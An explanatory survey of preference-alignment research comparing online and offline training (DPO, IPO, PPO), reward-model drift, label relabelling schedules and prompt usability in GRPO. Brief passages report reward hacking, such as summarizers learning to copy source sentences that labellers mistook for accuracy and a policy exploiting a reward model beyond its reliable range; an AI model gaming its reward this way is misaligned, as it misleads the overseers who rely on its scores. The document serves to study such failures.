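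Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this puzzle in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using small models from Google's T5 family. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human judgement and relabelled four public preference datasets. In the offline arm, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on these pairs. In the online arm, a preference model of the same size first trained on the same pairs, then judged the policy's new responses. Both arms used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of always increasing it.

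Tang and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting policy, so that neither method would look better only because it had moved the policy further. With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy over-optimized an imperfect objective. At the same KL divergence, online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. They then tested five explanations for this gap.

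| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data covers more kinds of responses | Save all the data from an online run, shuffle it and train offline on it | Little better than the original pairs, except on one dataset |
| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on responses from the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting policy |
| Online training has a more accurate classifier of pairs | Compare policies' accuracy on pairs with their win rates | The preference model was more accurate, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
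| Losses that compare two responses work badly offline | Fine-tune on the better response of each pair only | The gap remained, except on one dataset |
| Larger policies need no fresh responses | Train policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The coverage test is the most informative of these. An offline run that trains on the saved data in its original order repeats the online run exactly, because it starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. Shuffling the data changes only the order, yet it removed most of online training's advantage. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which agrees with the later finding that semi-online training works about as well as online training. The policy apparently needs to train on responses close to those it would currently generate, but they don't have to come from the latest weights.

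Coverage explains more in some settings than the main experiment suggests. Shuffled data came close to the online result on a dataset of chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena. It also matched the online result when training used only the better response of each pair, and with larger policies it closed much of the gap on two of three datasets.

Offline policies correctly identified the better of two stored responses 60% to 70% of the time. Online policies did no better than chance on the same pairs, yet they wrote better responses. During training, the log-probability of the preferred stored responses fell in every run, and it fell most in the offline runs. The loss can still decrease when this happens, as long as the log-probability of the rejected responses falls more. The lost probability must move to other texts, for which the dataset has no preference labels. In an online pair, the policy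 is likely to write either response, so moving probability from one to the other directly changes its output.

They also varied where the stored pairs came from. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better than pairs in which both came from later online policies, even when those two policies were far apart in training. A clear difference in quality, which drives delta learning, was not enough by itself in this setting. Tajwar and colleagues, who studied on-policy sampling at the same time, reached similar conclusions about its value. According to Tang and colleagues' account of that work, online training had no clear advantage when the highest-reward responses were already within the range of the offline data.

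### The contribution of a separate judge

Tang and colleagues' comparison, like many others, changes two things at once by giving the online arm both fresh responses and a separate preference model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) found in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that the preference model accounts for part of the gain.

The researchers trained Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on human comparisons relabelled by a larger reward model, which served as the ground truth. They ran iterative DPO for three rounds of generation and training, using a judge initialized from the same weights as the policy and trained on the same stored pairs. The judge predicted the ground-truth preferences better than a DPO policy did. One likely reason is that the judge uses a single small layer to reduce a response to one score, while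 a policy's preference depends on the probabilities of every token, so the policy can more easily memorize noise in the labels. When the researchers flipped labels at random, only the policy could memorize them.

They then used the judge without any new responses. Instead of treating each stored pair as a certain win for one side, the policy learned from the probability that the judge gave to each side, mixed with the original label. The 2.8B policies had these win rates, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the preferred responses in the dataset:

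| Method | Accurate labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time, accurate labels (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| Stored responses, judge's probabilities | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With accurate labels, the judge's probabilities gave about half of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO. Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe the two methods as comparable, but a gap of almost five points remains, and fresh responses are the most likely cause. In the last column of win rates, where 45% of the labels were flipped, iterative DPO produced a model much worse than the one it started from, because each round trained on the judge's mistakes about new responses.

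Lanchantin and colleagues used the same judge for their offline and online runs, so the separate judge cannot explain their results. But a separate judge probably explains part of the difference in studies that compare an online method with DPO on human labels.

### The theory of improving coverage

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why regenerating responses helps, based on the idea that each update makes the next batch of responses more informative.

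They describe a response *y* to a prompt *x* by a list of numerical features, φ(*x*, *y*), and consider policies that reweight the starting policy π<sub>0</sub> according to those features:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta^\top \phi(x, y)\big)$$

The target policy π\* is the one that best balances the true reward against the KL penalty. Let *V*(π) be the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much they vary among a policy's responses to the same prompt. The coverage coefficient of a sampling policy π is then

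$$C_{\pi \to \pi^*} = \inf\{\,C > 0 : V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi)\,\}$$

The symbol ⪯ means that the inequality holds for every weighted combination of features. *C* is the largest factor by which the target's responses vary more than the sampled ones in any such combination, so a low coefficient means good coverage.

Suppose the only feature is whether a solution shows its working. The target policy shows working in half of its responses, and the starting policy in one of a thousand. A yes-or-no feature with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for the target and about 0.001 for the starting policy, so the coefficient *C* is about 250. Nearly every sampled pair contains two solutions without working, and comparing them gives no information about the feature. If the first update raises the frequency to one in ten, *C* falls to 2.8, and a new batch of the same size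 contains many useful pairs. An offline learner keeps drawing from the starting policy, for which *C* is still about 250.

For the convergence rates, let *R* be a bound on the distance between the parameters of the starting and target policies, and *C*(*R*) the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within that distance of the target. To get within a distance ε of the target, the number of labelled pairs required is, leaving out constants, most logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of features,

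$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The offline expression is a worst-case lower bound for any method whose pairs all come from the starting policy, while the on-policy expression is an upper bound for repeated rounds of ordinary DPO. Offline, higher precision multiplies the number of pairs that poor coverage requires. On-policy, the two requirements are largely separate, and the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches the limit set by the batch size. As an illustration of the scaling only, if *R* is 10, *C*(*R*) is 22,000 and ε is 0.1, the formulas give 2.2 million pairs offline and about 100,000 on-policy.

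The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the judge matches the true preferences exactly, and that some policy of the given form equals the target. It also assumes that the target's responses vary in every feature and that the coverage coefficient does not grow too irregularly with distance. Each batch must also be larger than roughly *C*(*R*) pairs. Fresh sampling does not remove this initial requirement, because a policy that almost never writes a good response learns almost nothing from its own samples, fresh or not.

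Kim and colleagues also tested the prediction. On a summarization task, a small Pythia policy kept improving over five rounds of on-policy DPO. When they trained instead for five passes over the first round's data, performance levelled off early and declined after the first pass. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 32.0 to 45.4 after three on-policy rounds and to 41.3 after three off-policy passes. One on-policy round gave 39.8, less than the score after three off-policy passes, so in this experiment the advantage appeared only with repeated refreshing.

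The theory is compatible with Tang and colleagues' shuffling test, where offline training did poorly even though its data had the coverage of an online run. The offline bound assumes that all pairs come from one fixed policy, while the shuffled data came from a series of improving policies. The theory also concerns how many pairs are needed to identify the target, assuming that training finds the policy that fits them best. It does not cover the order in which a neural network sees the examples, which was the only thing that Tang and colleagues changed. Poor coverage can therefore limit what a model learns from a dataset sampled from the starting policy, and training in an arbitrary order can still fail to make full use of data with good coverage.

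The theory does not require all data to be on-policy either. Kim and colleagues designed a sampler that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed before training so that the responses vary in every feature. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the required number of pairs no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. Using this sampler with a real language model would require a usable list of features and a calculation for every prompt.

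### When stored responses work better

The strongest contrary evidence comes from weaker models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO for two rounds and tried every order of stored and on-policy data. The stored responses came from UltraFeedback, and the preference model PairRM labelled both kinds of response. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

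| Data in the two rounds | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own (on-policy) responses, and Phi-2 always gained more from stored ones, though Phi-2's scores barely changed. For Zephyr, the better source depended on the stage of training. Stored data improved the starting model by 12.7 points and on-policy data by 5.6. After one round of training on stored data, on-policy data added 12.5 points and stored data added 3.0.

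Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, a model rarely writes responses that the judge would rate highly, and it benefits from diverse examples of what the judge prefers. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it can already produce good responses, and high-quality data helps more than diverse data. To separate the effects of quality and diversity from the effect of who wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better but less diverse than the stored ones. This training added 5.4 points when applied to the starting model and 8.6 after a round on stored data, as the two-stage account predicts. The test used one model and one substitute dataset, and Llama-3's responses also differ in other ways from those of UltraFeedback's many models.

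To decide which data to use, Sun and colleagues propose comparing two of the policy's responses to each prompt with two stored ones. If the judge prefers the policy's responses in more than half of the comparisons, the developer should train on-policy. That share was at least 0.62 for Llama-3 and at most 0.25 for Phi-2. For Zephyr, it rose from 0.40 at the start to 0.66 after training on stored data. The rule failed for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training, when the share was 0.58 but stored data improved the model more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons with the stored ones after the results were adjusted for length.

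Results were similar with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, for which stored data was better in every comparison. They were also mostly similar with another preference loss, SLiC-HF. But with that loss, Llama-3's score fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when on-policy data followed stored data, even though the rule favoured on-policy data.

The rule depends on the stored dataset and the judge as well as the model, so the same model can be in different stages for different datasets. In practice, the two-stage theory may only mean that a model gains more from other models' responses while those are clearly better than its own. This reading also agrees with the initial cost in Kim and colleagues' theory. Most of the recent evidence for online training, including Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, starts from instruction-tuned models that already write reasonable responses.

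Mixing on-policy and off-policy data is a possible compromise. *InCo-DPO* (2025) also starts from the observation that a model's ability limits the quality of its on-policy data, especially for small models. The method balances response quality against distance from the policy, and its data outperformed both purely on-policy and purely off-policy data. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, argue that fixed rules for combining the two are inadequate because they do not adapt to what the model has already learned.

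### Rewriting stored responses in the model's own style

If stored responses are good but unlike the policy's own, the policy can rewrite them. In *Beyond Online Sampling*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had the current model paraphrase both responses in every stored pair while keeping their content, then trained on the new pairs with DPO. They assume that a response's likelihood under the policy depends mostly on its style, and its quality mostly on its content. If so, the paraphrases are close to on-policy and the old labels remain valid, so no judge has to score the paraphrases.

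The method also requires less sampling, since paraphrasing always takes two samples per pair. To build an on-policy pair in maths, the model has to give both a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, which takes many attempts if the problem is very easy or very hard for it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues proved that building pairs for a fraction *f* of the prompts takes at least 2 + 1/*f* samples per pair on average. For half of the prompts the minimum is four, and in practice they needed 7.6 to 7.9.

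The chat experiments used two existing datasets with the same prompts, one with responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct and the other with responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model's own responses served as its on-policy data and the other model's as its stored data. For maths, the stored data combined correct solutions from a public dataset with incorrect answers from the model itself. The maths scores are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and the chat scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

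| Training data | Maths, Mistral | Maths, Llama-3 | Chat, Mistral | Chat, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.3 | 74.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 |
| Stored | 48.7 | 73.0 | 27.3 | 30.5 |
| On-policy | 50.9 | 79.3 | 24.5 | 34.6 |
| Paraphrased | 51.5 | 79.0 | 28.9 | 31.0 |

In maths, paraphrasing did as well as on-policy sampling after one round. In chat, Mistral improved more when trained on Llama-3's responses than on its own, and most when trained on its own paraphrases of Llama-3's. Llama-3 did best with its own responses and gained little from rewriting Mistral's. Sun and colleagues' results would predict this pattern, since Llama-3 is the stronger model.

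After a second round of training, on-policy sampling pulled ahead by 1.5 points in maths for Mistral and 2.0 for Llama-3. In a separate chat experiment with Llama-3, where a stronger reward model chose the on-policy pairs, on-policy sampling led by 47.9 to 41.0 after one round and by 50.3 to 45.9 after two. Paraphrasing rewords solutions but does not add the policy's latest mistakes to the data. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

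The assumption that paraphrasing changes style but not content holds only approximately. Llama-3 kept the original final answer in 91% of correct solutions and 87% of incorrect ones, while Mistral kept it in 78% and 75%. Some of the paraphrased maths pairs therefore have wrong labels. In chat, the labels improved. A reward model's rankings matched about 66% of the stored labels before paraphrasing and about 80% afterwards, so part of the chat gain may come from clearer pairs rather than a closer match to the policy's style.

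## Relabelling examples as the model changes

Relabelling assigns new labels to existing texts, unlike paraphrasing, which rewrites the texts and keeps their labels. It is worth doing only if the old labels have become wrong, and how soon that happens depends on what the labels describe.

A reference answer depends on the problem rather than on the model being trained. If the answer to a word problem is that a baker has 27 rolls left, it stays correct however well the model counts, so a developer can reuse the label in every run. The label needs correcting only if someone wrote it incorrectly or the developer changes the rules for a good answer.

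A reward model predicts how a person would judge a response, and its predictions are most reliable for responses like those in its training data. Suppose that data compares summaries of 20 to 60 words, and people usually preferred the longer one because the shorter one left something out. The reward model may learn that longer is better. This works until the policy starts writing 200-word summaries, which score highly although people would find them tedious. The old comparisons are still correct, but the reward model no longer generalizes correctly from them to what the policy writes.

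A label can also describe the policy. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a grade-school maths problem, but switched to 622 in at least nine of ten attempts when the researchers added a short misleading statement. The right label for "Would this edit change your answer?" is therefore yes. If further training taught the model to ignore such statements, the right label would become no, although neither prompt had changed. Estimates of how difficult a prompt is for the policy also go out of date as the policy changes.

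### Keeping a reward model accurate

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a reward model loses accuracy as the policy is trained. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons of the starting policy's responses, but then use it to score the current policy's responses. If the reward model cannot reproduce human judgement everywhere, the best fit for the old responses is generally not the best fit for the new ones. Even an unlimited number of comparisons of the old responses would not solve this.

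Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried an early remedy at OpenAI. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters using PPO, and kept asking people to compare the current policy's responses while the run continued. For each prompt, a labeller picked the best of four responses. Before training episode *n*, the researchers required this many labels:

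$$l(n) = L_0 + (L - L_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *L*<sub>0</sub> is the number of labels at the start, *L* the number at the end, and *N* the total number of episodes (two million). Under this schedule, three quarters of the additional labels were due by the halfway point. If the labellers fell behind, training paused. The researchers trained the reward model before the run and retrained it 19 times during it. Each time, they restarted from the pretrained language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far, including those on responses from older policies.

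Ziegler and colleagues also trained policies offline, with all the labels on the starting model's responses. In two style tasks, which asked for cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations of a story, 5,000 labels worked about equally well either way. People preferred the online policy's text in 50% of comparisons for one task and 52% for the other. In summarization, with 60,000 labels, people preferred the online policy's summaries in 64% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. The researchers suggest that online labels made no difference in the style tasks because those tasks need very little data.

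The summarization result is weaker than it looks because outcomes varied a good deal between training runs, and runs with human labels are expensive to repeat. On the Reddit posts, the online policy trained with 60,000 labels lost 60% of its comparisons against one trained with 30,000, a difference nearly as large as that between online and offline policies.

Online labelling also made mistakes harder to catch. The summarizers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred their summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, probably because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. By the time the researchers noticed that a labeller was unreliable, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead. The developer trains the policy against a frozen reward model,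 collects and checks a new batch of comparisons from that policy, and then retrains.

Meta later worked this way on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers retrained the reward model, which started from Llama 3.1 70B, on all the comparisons collected up to that point. Some comparisons came from recorded chats, where annotators judged only the last response, and others from live chats, where annotators talked to the character and judged every turn. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in each batch that a reward model predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

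| Batch of comparisons (2024) | Recorded chats: before retraining | Retrained with this batch | Final reward model | Live chats: before retraining | Retrained with this batch | Final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | – | 72.5 | 74.2 | – | 60.8 | 64.4 |
| 18 October | 57.2 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 50.3 | 64.4 | 63.1 |
| 18 November | 55.7 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 51.0 | 62.8 | 64.8 |
| 29 December | 61.9 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 54.6 | 66.9 | 66.9 |

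A reward model that was only one batch behind did little better than chance on live chats. Retraining it on the new batch raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points across live and recorded chats, but accuracy on earlier batches barely changed. Training on three more batches raised accuracy on September's recorded chats by 1.7 points, and training on two more lowered accuracy on October's live chats by 1.3 points. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct patterns of preference. The old comparisons remained useful for the cases they covered but did not prepare the reward model for the next batch.

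The policy's new responses are only one possible reason for the drop in accuracy. Meta also added image generation to the chats after launch, and the conversations changed. Some of the remaining error comes from disagreement between people. In a separate test, reward models matched about 59% of labels from a single annotator, but about 71% of those on which three annotators agreed.

The twelfth version moved beyond the range in which its reward model was reliable. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with a usual range of 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, the figure was 43.7%. In a test with real users, engagement depth among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

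### Cheaper ways to update the judge

Ackermann and colleagues update a reward model without collecting new human comparisons, which are expensive. They retrain it on the old comparisons, giving each pair more weight the more likely the current policy is to write its two responses, relative to the starting policy. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, measured with a larger reward model instead of human judges.

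Most of the gain probably comes from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one and so lets the policy move further. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights also varied very little, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to limit noise. Even a pair that had become a million times more likely counted for less than 2% more. Retraining every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining every 25,000 or 50,000, possibly because PPO's second network, which predicts rewards, had to start again after each change.

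New labels take little work if a verifier can supply them. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) keeps a reward model up to date by training it on the policy's latest rollouts, each labelled by its outcome. Easy prompts produce almost only correct answers, so the method gives more weight to rare outcomes, such as a wrong answer to a prompt the policy usually gets right.

Some developers avoid a separate reward model. In DeepSeek V4, the policy judges answers against written criteria, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), DeepSeek does not report whether the judge's scores are calibrated, for example whether about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are in fact correct.

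Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment suggests that a good judge can sometimes be left unchanged as the policy trains. They calibrated a 26-billion-parameter judge once, on 1,024 labelled maths solutions from other models, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps of GRPO. The judge was never given a reference answer. Accuracy on Math500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from reference answers. On the policy's own responses, the judge's probabilities differed from the rates of correct answers by about 7 percentage points on average, and the researchers found no sign that this gap grew during training.

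The judge was much larger than the policy, and the question had a definite answer, which makes this an easier case than predicting people's preferences. The judge was less reliable on hard problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave solutions an average 28% probability of being correct, but 17% were correct. A longer run could also expose faults that do not appear within 100 steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports such a case in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, where a corrected reward function stopped working well once training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

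### Labels about the model itself

Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. To label an edit to a prompt, they sampled several answers to each version and checked whether the answer changed. They normally computed the labels once, from the starting model. Because the model changes during training, they also tested recomputing the labels.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to estimate the probability that an edit to a prompt will change its answer. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank, which limits how complex it can be, was 32. Every 30, 62 or 125 steps, they picked 100 or 1,000 records, ran the current model on the original and edited prompts again, and overwrote the old labels.

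The model was trained on two kinds of target text. One contained only the probability, and the other also included the model's answers to both prompts. The score is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an edit that changes its answer than to one that doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Records relabelled | Every how many steps | Target with answers | Target with probability only |
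|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.731 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 125 | 0.719 | 0.652 |
| 100 | 62 | 0.723 | 0.643 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.724 | 0.678 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 0.725 | 0.633 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 0.718 | 0.641 |
| 1,000 | 30 | Ran out of time | 0.693 |

Relabelling added 25% to 60% to the running time without improving the results when the target included answers. When the target was the probability alone, two relabelling settings beat the run without relabelling, but that run seems to have been unlucky, since five runs without relabelling had an average score of 0.708, higher than any relabelled run with that target. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model's answers had changed too little after about 250 steps for new labels to matter, and advise against relabelling in this setting.

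Some of the schedules could hardly have made a difference. The training set had roughly 17,000 records, and most runs reached their best score after two passes, or around 260 steps. Relabelling 100 records every 125 steps would have renewed about 1% of the labels by then. The experiment also compared final scores without measuring the share of labels that had become false.

A longer run, a higher LoRA rank or full fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour more, and changes accumulate during training. A label flips only when the model's usual answer changes, so a small shift may leave nearly all labels correct while bringing many of them closer to flipping. The result is good evidence against relabelling in short LoRA runs of this kind, but it is little evidence about runs of several thousand steps.

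In reinforcement learning, every relabelling schedule lowered the score, from 0.700 to between 0.506 and 0.665. Relabelling 500 records at a time lowered it more than relabelling 100. Labels that had barely changed could not have caused these drops, so the new labels must have differed from the old. The model may have changed more than in supervised fine-tuning, or the new measurements may have been noisy. For example, if an edit changes the answer in 60% of attempts, a label based on the majority of five attempts would be yes 68% of the time and no 32% of the time, even if the model stayed the same.

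Labels about a model's knowledge can go out of date faster. To teach a model to admit ignorance, developers often ask it a set of questions and replace the target answer with "I don't know" wherever it fails. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses this method because it is widely adopted. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that fine-tuning can enable the model to answer some of these questions while their target answer is still "I don't know".

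They measured this with a short trial run on questions the model already answered correctly and confidently. Depending on the length of the trial, the model became more likely to answer correctly on 63% to 69% of the MMLU questions it had initially got wrong more often than not. For TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, the figure was 12% to 23%. Not all of these questions crossed the threshold for a new label, so the share of false labels was lower.

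Zhu and colleagues then used the trial run to predict which labels would become outdated. They removed every "I don't know" example whose question had become easier, and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. This requires one extra run and one extra round of measurement, however long the main run is. They scored the results by the percentage of correct answers minus a penalty for wrong ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the examples raised the score by 6 to 9 points on four test sets. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the score by 1 to 2 points on open-ended questions and lowered it by up to 1 point on multiple-choice ones.

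The filtering was meant to stop the model from refusing questions it could answer, but Llama 3 refused more often afterwards, so the gains did not come from fewer refusals. On MMLU, its correct answers fell from 57.5% to 53.3% and its wrong answers from 15.3% to 9.6%. The filtering made the model more selective, which may be useful, but this is not clear evidence that expired labels had caused the excessive refusals.

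### Replacing weak demonstrations

A stored answer may also have been poor from the start, and a better model can help to replace it. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied datasets in which both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable, as they might be for tasks that people find difficult. Their method, iterative label refinement, repeats these steps:

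1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the other half, where it cannot repeat mistakes it has memorized.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the stored one.
4. Replace the stored answer if the annotator prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident choices.
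5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model from scratch on the updated dataset.

The method works because a model fine-tuned on flawed demonstrations often gives answers to new prompts that are better than the demonstrations. The comparisons are still necessary, since performance fell when the researchers replaced the same share of answers without asking the annotator.

The experiments compared label refinement with several rounds of DPO in four settings, covering maths, database queries and safe instruction-following. A small model supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons for a larger one. Label refinement improved the larger model in every setting, while DPO improved it little or not at all and sometimes made it worse. DPO also worked when the comparisons came from a judge that always chose correctly.

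Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to the constant β. A small β lets the policy move far enough to unlearn the bad demonstrations, but also lets it learn the judge's mistakes. A large β keeps the policy close to a starting model that has already learned the bad demonstrations. Label refinement avoids this tradeoff because each round starts from the pretrained model, so errors remain only if they are still in the data.

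The researchers repeated the experiment with people who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. After two rounds, label refinement had improved the model more than DPO had, though workers accepted fewer replacements in the second round.

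The comparison does not isolate the effect of relabelling, because the two methods also differ in their loss and in where each round starts. Ye and colleagues did not test PPO with a separate reward model. The human comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable despite the time limit, so the strongest evidence for the method comes from simulated annotators.

### When relabelling pays

A simple cost model gives a rule. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the labels expires at each training step, that computing one label costs *c*, and that leaving one wrong label in the dataset for one step does harm *h*, measured in the same units as the cost. If the developer relabels the whole dataset every *T* steps, an average of *fT*/2 of the labels are out of date at any time. The total cost per label and step, and the interval that minimizes it, are

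$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{hfT}{2}, \qquad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{hf}}$$

Labels that expire four times as fast need renewing twice as often, and labels that cost four times as much need renewing half as often. For a run of *L* steps, relabelling once at the halfway point pays if

$$\frac{hfL^2}{4} > c$$

If labels become wrong at a constant rate, the benefit of relabelling once grows with the square of the run's length, because a longer run produces more wrong labels and trains on them for longer. Relabelling once in a run of 2,500 steps therefore brings a hundred times the benefit it would bring in a run of 250.

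For reference answers, *f* is zero, so relabelling is never worthwhile. For verifiable outcomes, *c* is close to zero, so a developer can renew labels almost continuously. Human comparisons for a reward model are expensive, which favours large, infrequent batches, although the results from Meta suggest that a few weeks between batches can be too long.

A developer won't know *h* in advance, but can estimate how many labels are out of date by relabelling a random sample of a few hundred examples. If 2% have changed, relabelling the whole dataset means computing 50 labels for each one corrected, compared with four if 25% have changed. Labelling the sample twice with the same checkpoint shows how much of the change is noise. If the old labels differ from the new ones no more than the two new sets differ from each other, relabelling would only replace one set of random errors with another.

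## Which prompts are usable and how the pool changes across epochs

A prompt can have a correct reference answer and still be unusable for training. If the policy always solves the baker problem, or never does, every response in a GRPO group gets the same reward and the prompt has no effect on the update. Whether a prompt is usable therefore depends on the policy's pass rate, which can change from one epoch (one pass through the prompts) to the next even if the dataset stays the same.

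### Usability under different training methods

Some developers fine-tune the policy on its own correct answers, an older form of self-training. A prompt is then usable if at least one sampled response is correct. GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards needs at least one correct and one incorrect response, and so does DPO on pairs that set a correct response against an incorrect one. If the pass rate is *p* and the developer samples *G* independent responses, the probabilities that a prompt is usable are

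$$U_{\text{correct}} = 1 - (1-p)^G, \qquad U_{\text{both}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Here (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup> is the probability that every response fails, and *p*<sup>*G*</sup> is the probability that every response succeeds. The two formulas give nearly the same value on hard prompts, where the responses are very unlikely to all be correct, but diverge on easy prompts.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts and samples eight responses to each. Early in training, the policy has a pass rate of 0.01 on 400 prompts, 0.5 on another 400 and 0.99 on the remaining 200. As the policy improves, these counts change to 150, 250 and 600. The table gives the expected number of usable prompts.

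| Pass rate | Prompts: early | Prompts: later | Training on correct answers: early | Later | Training on both outcomes: early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 150 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 250 | 398 | 249 | 397 | 248 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 600 | 200 | 600 | 15 | 46 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 629 | 861 | 443 | 306 |

As the policy improves, the pool of prompts that yield a correct answer grows by more than a third, while the other pool shrinks by almost a third. But by the later stage, the policy already solves 70% of the prompts in the larger pool at a rate of 99%, so most of that data only reinforces what the policy already does.

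When training needs both passing and failing responses to a prompt, a hard prompt becomes usable once the model sometimes solves it and stops being usable once the model almost always does. With eight responses, a prompt has at least a 50% chance of producing both outcomes while its pass rate is between about 8% and 92%. In the example, 250 prompts have left the hard group and 400 have joined the easy group, so the middle group has lost 150. With harder prompts, the pool can grow instead. If 800 prompts start at a pass rate of 1% and 200 at 50%, the expected number of usable prompts is 260. If the counts later become 400 at 1%, 500 at 50% and 100 at 99%, it rises to 535.

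Larger groups widen the range of pass rates at which a prompt is usable. At a pass rate of 0.01, a group of eight contains both passing and failing responses 8% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. But the larger group requires eight times as many responses, so the developer gets slightly fewer usable groups per response.

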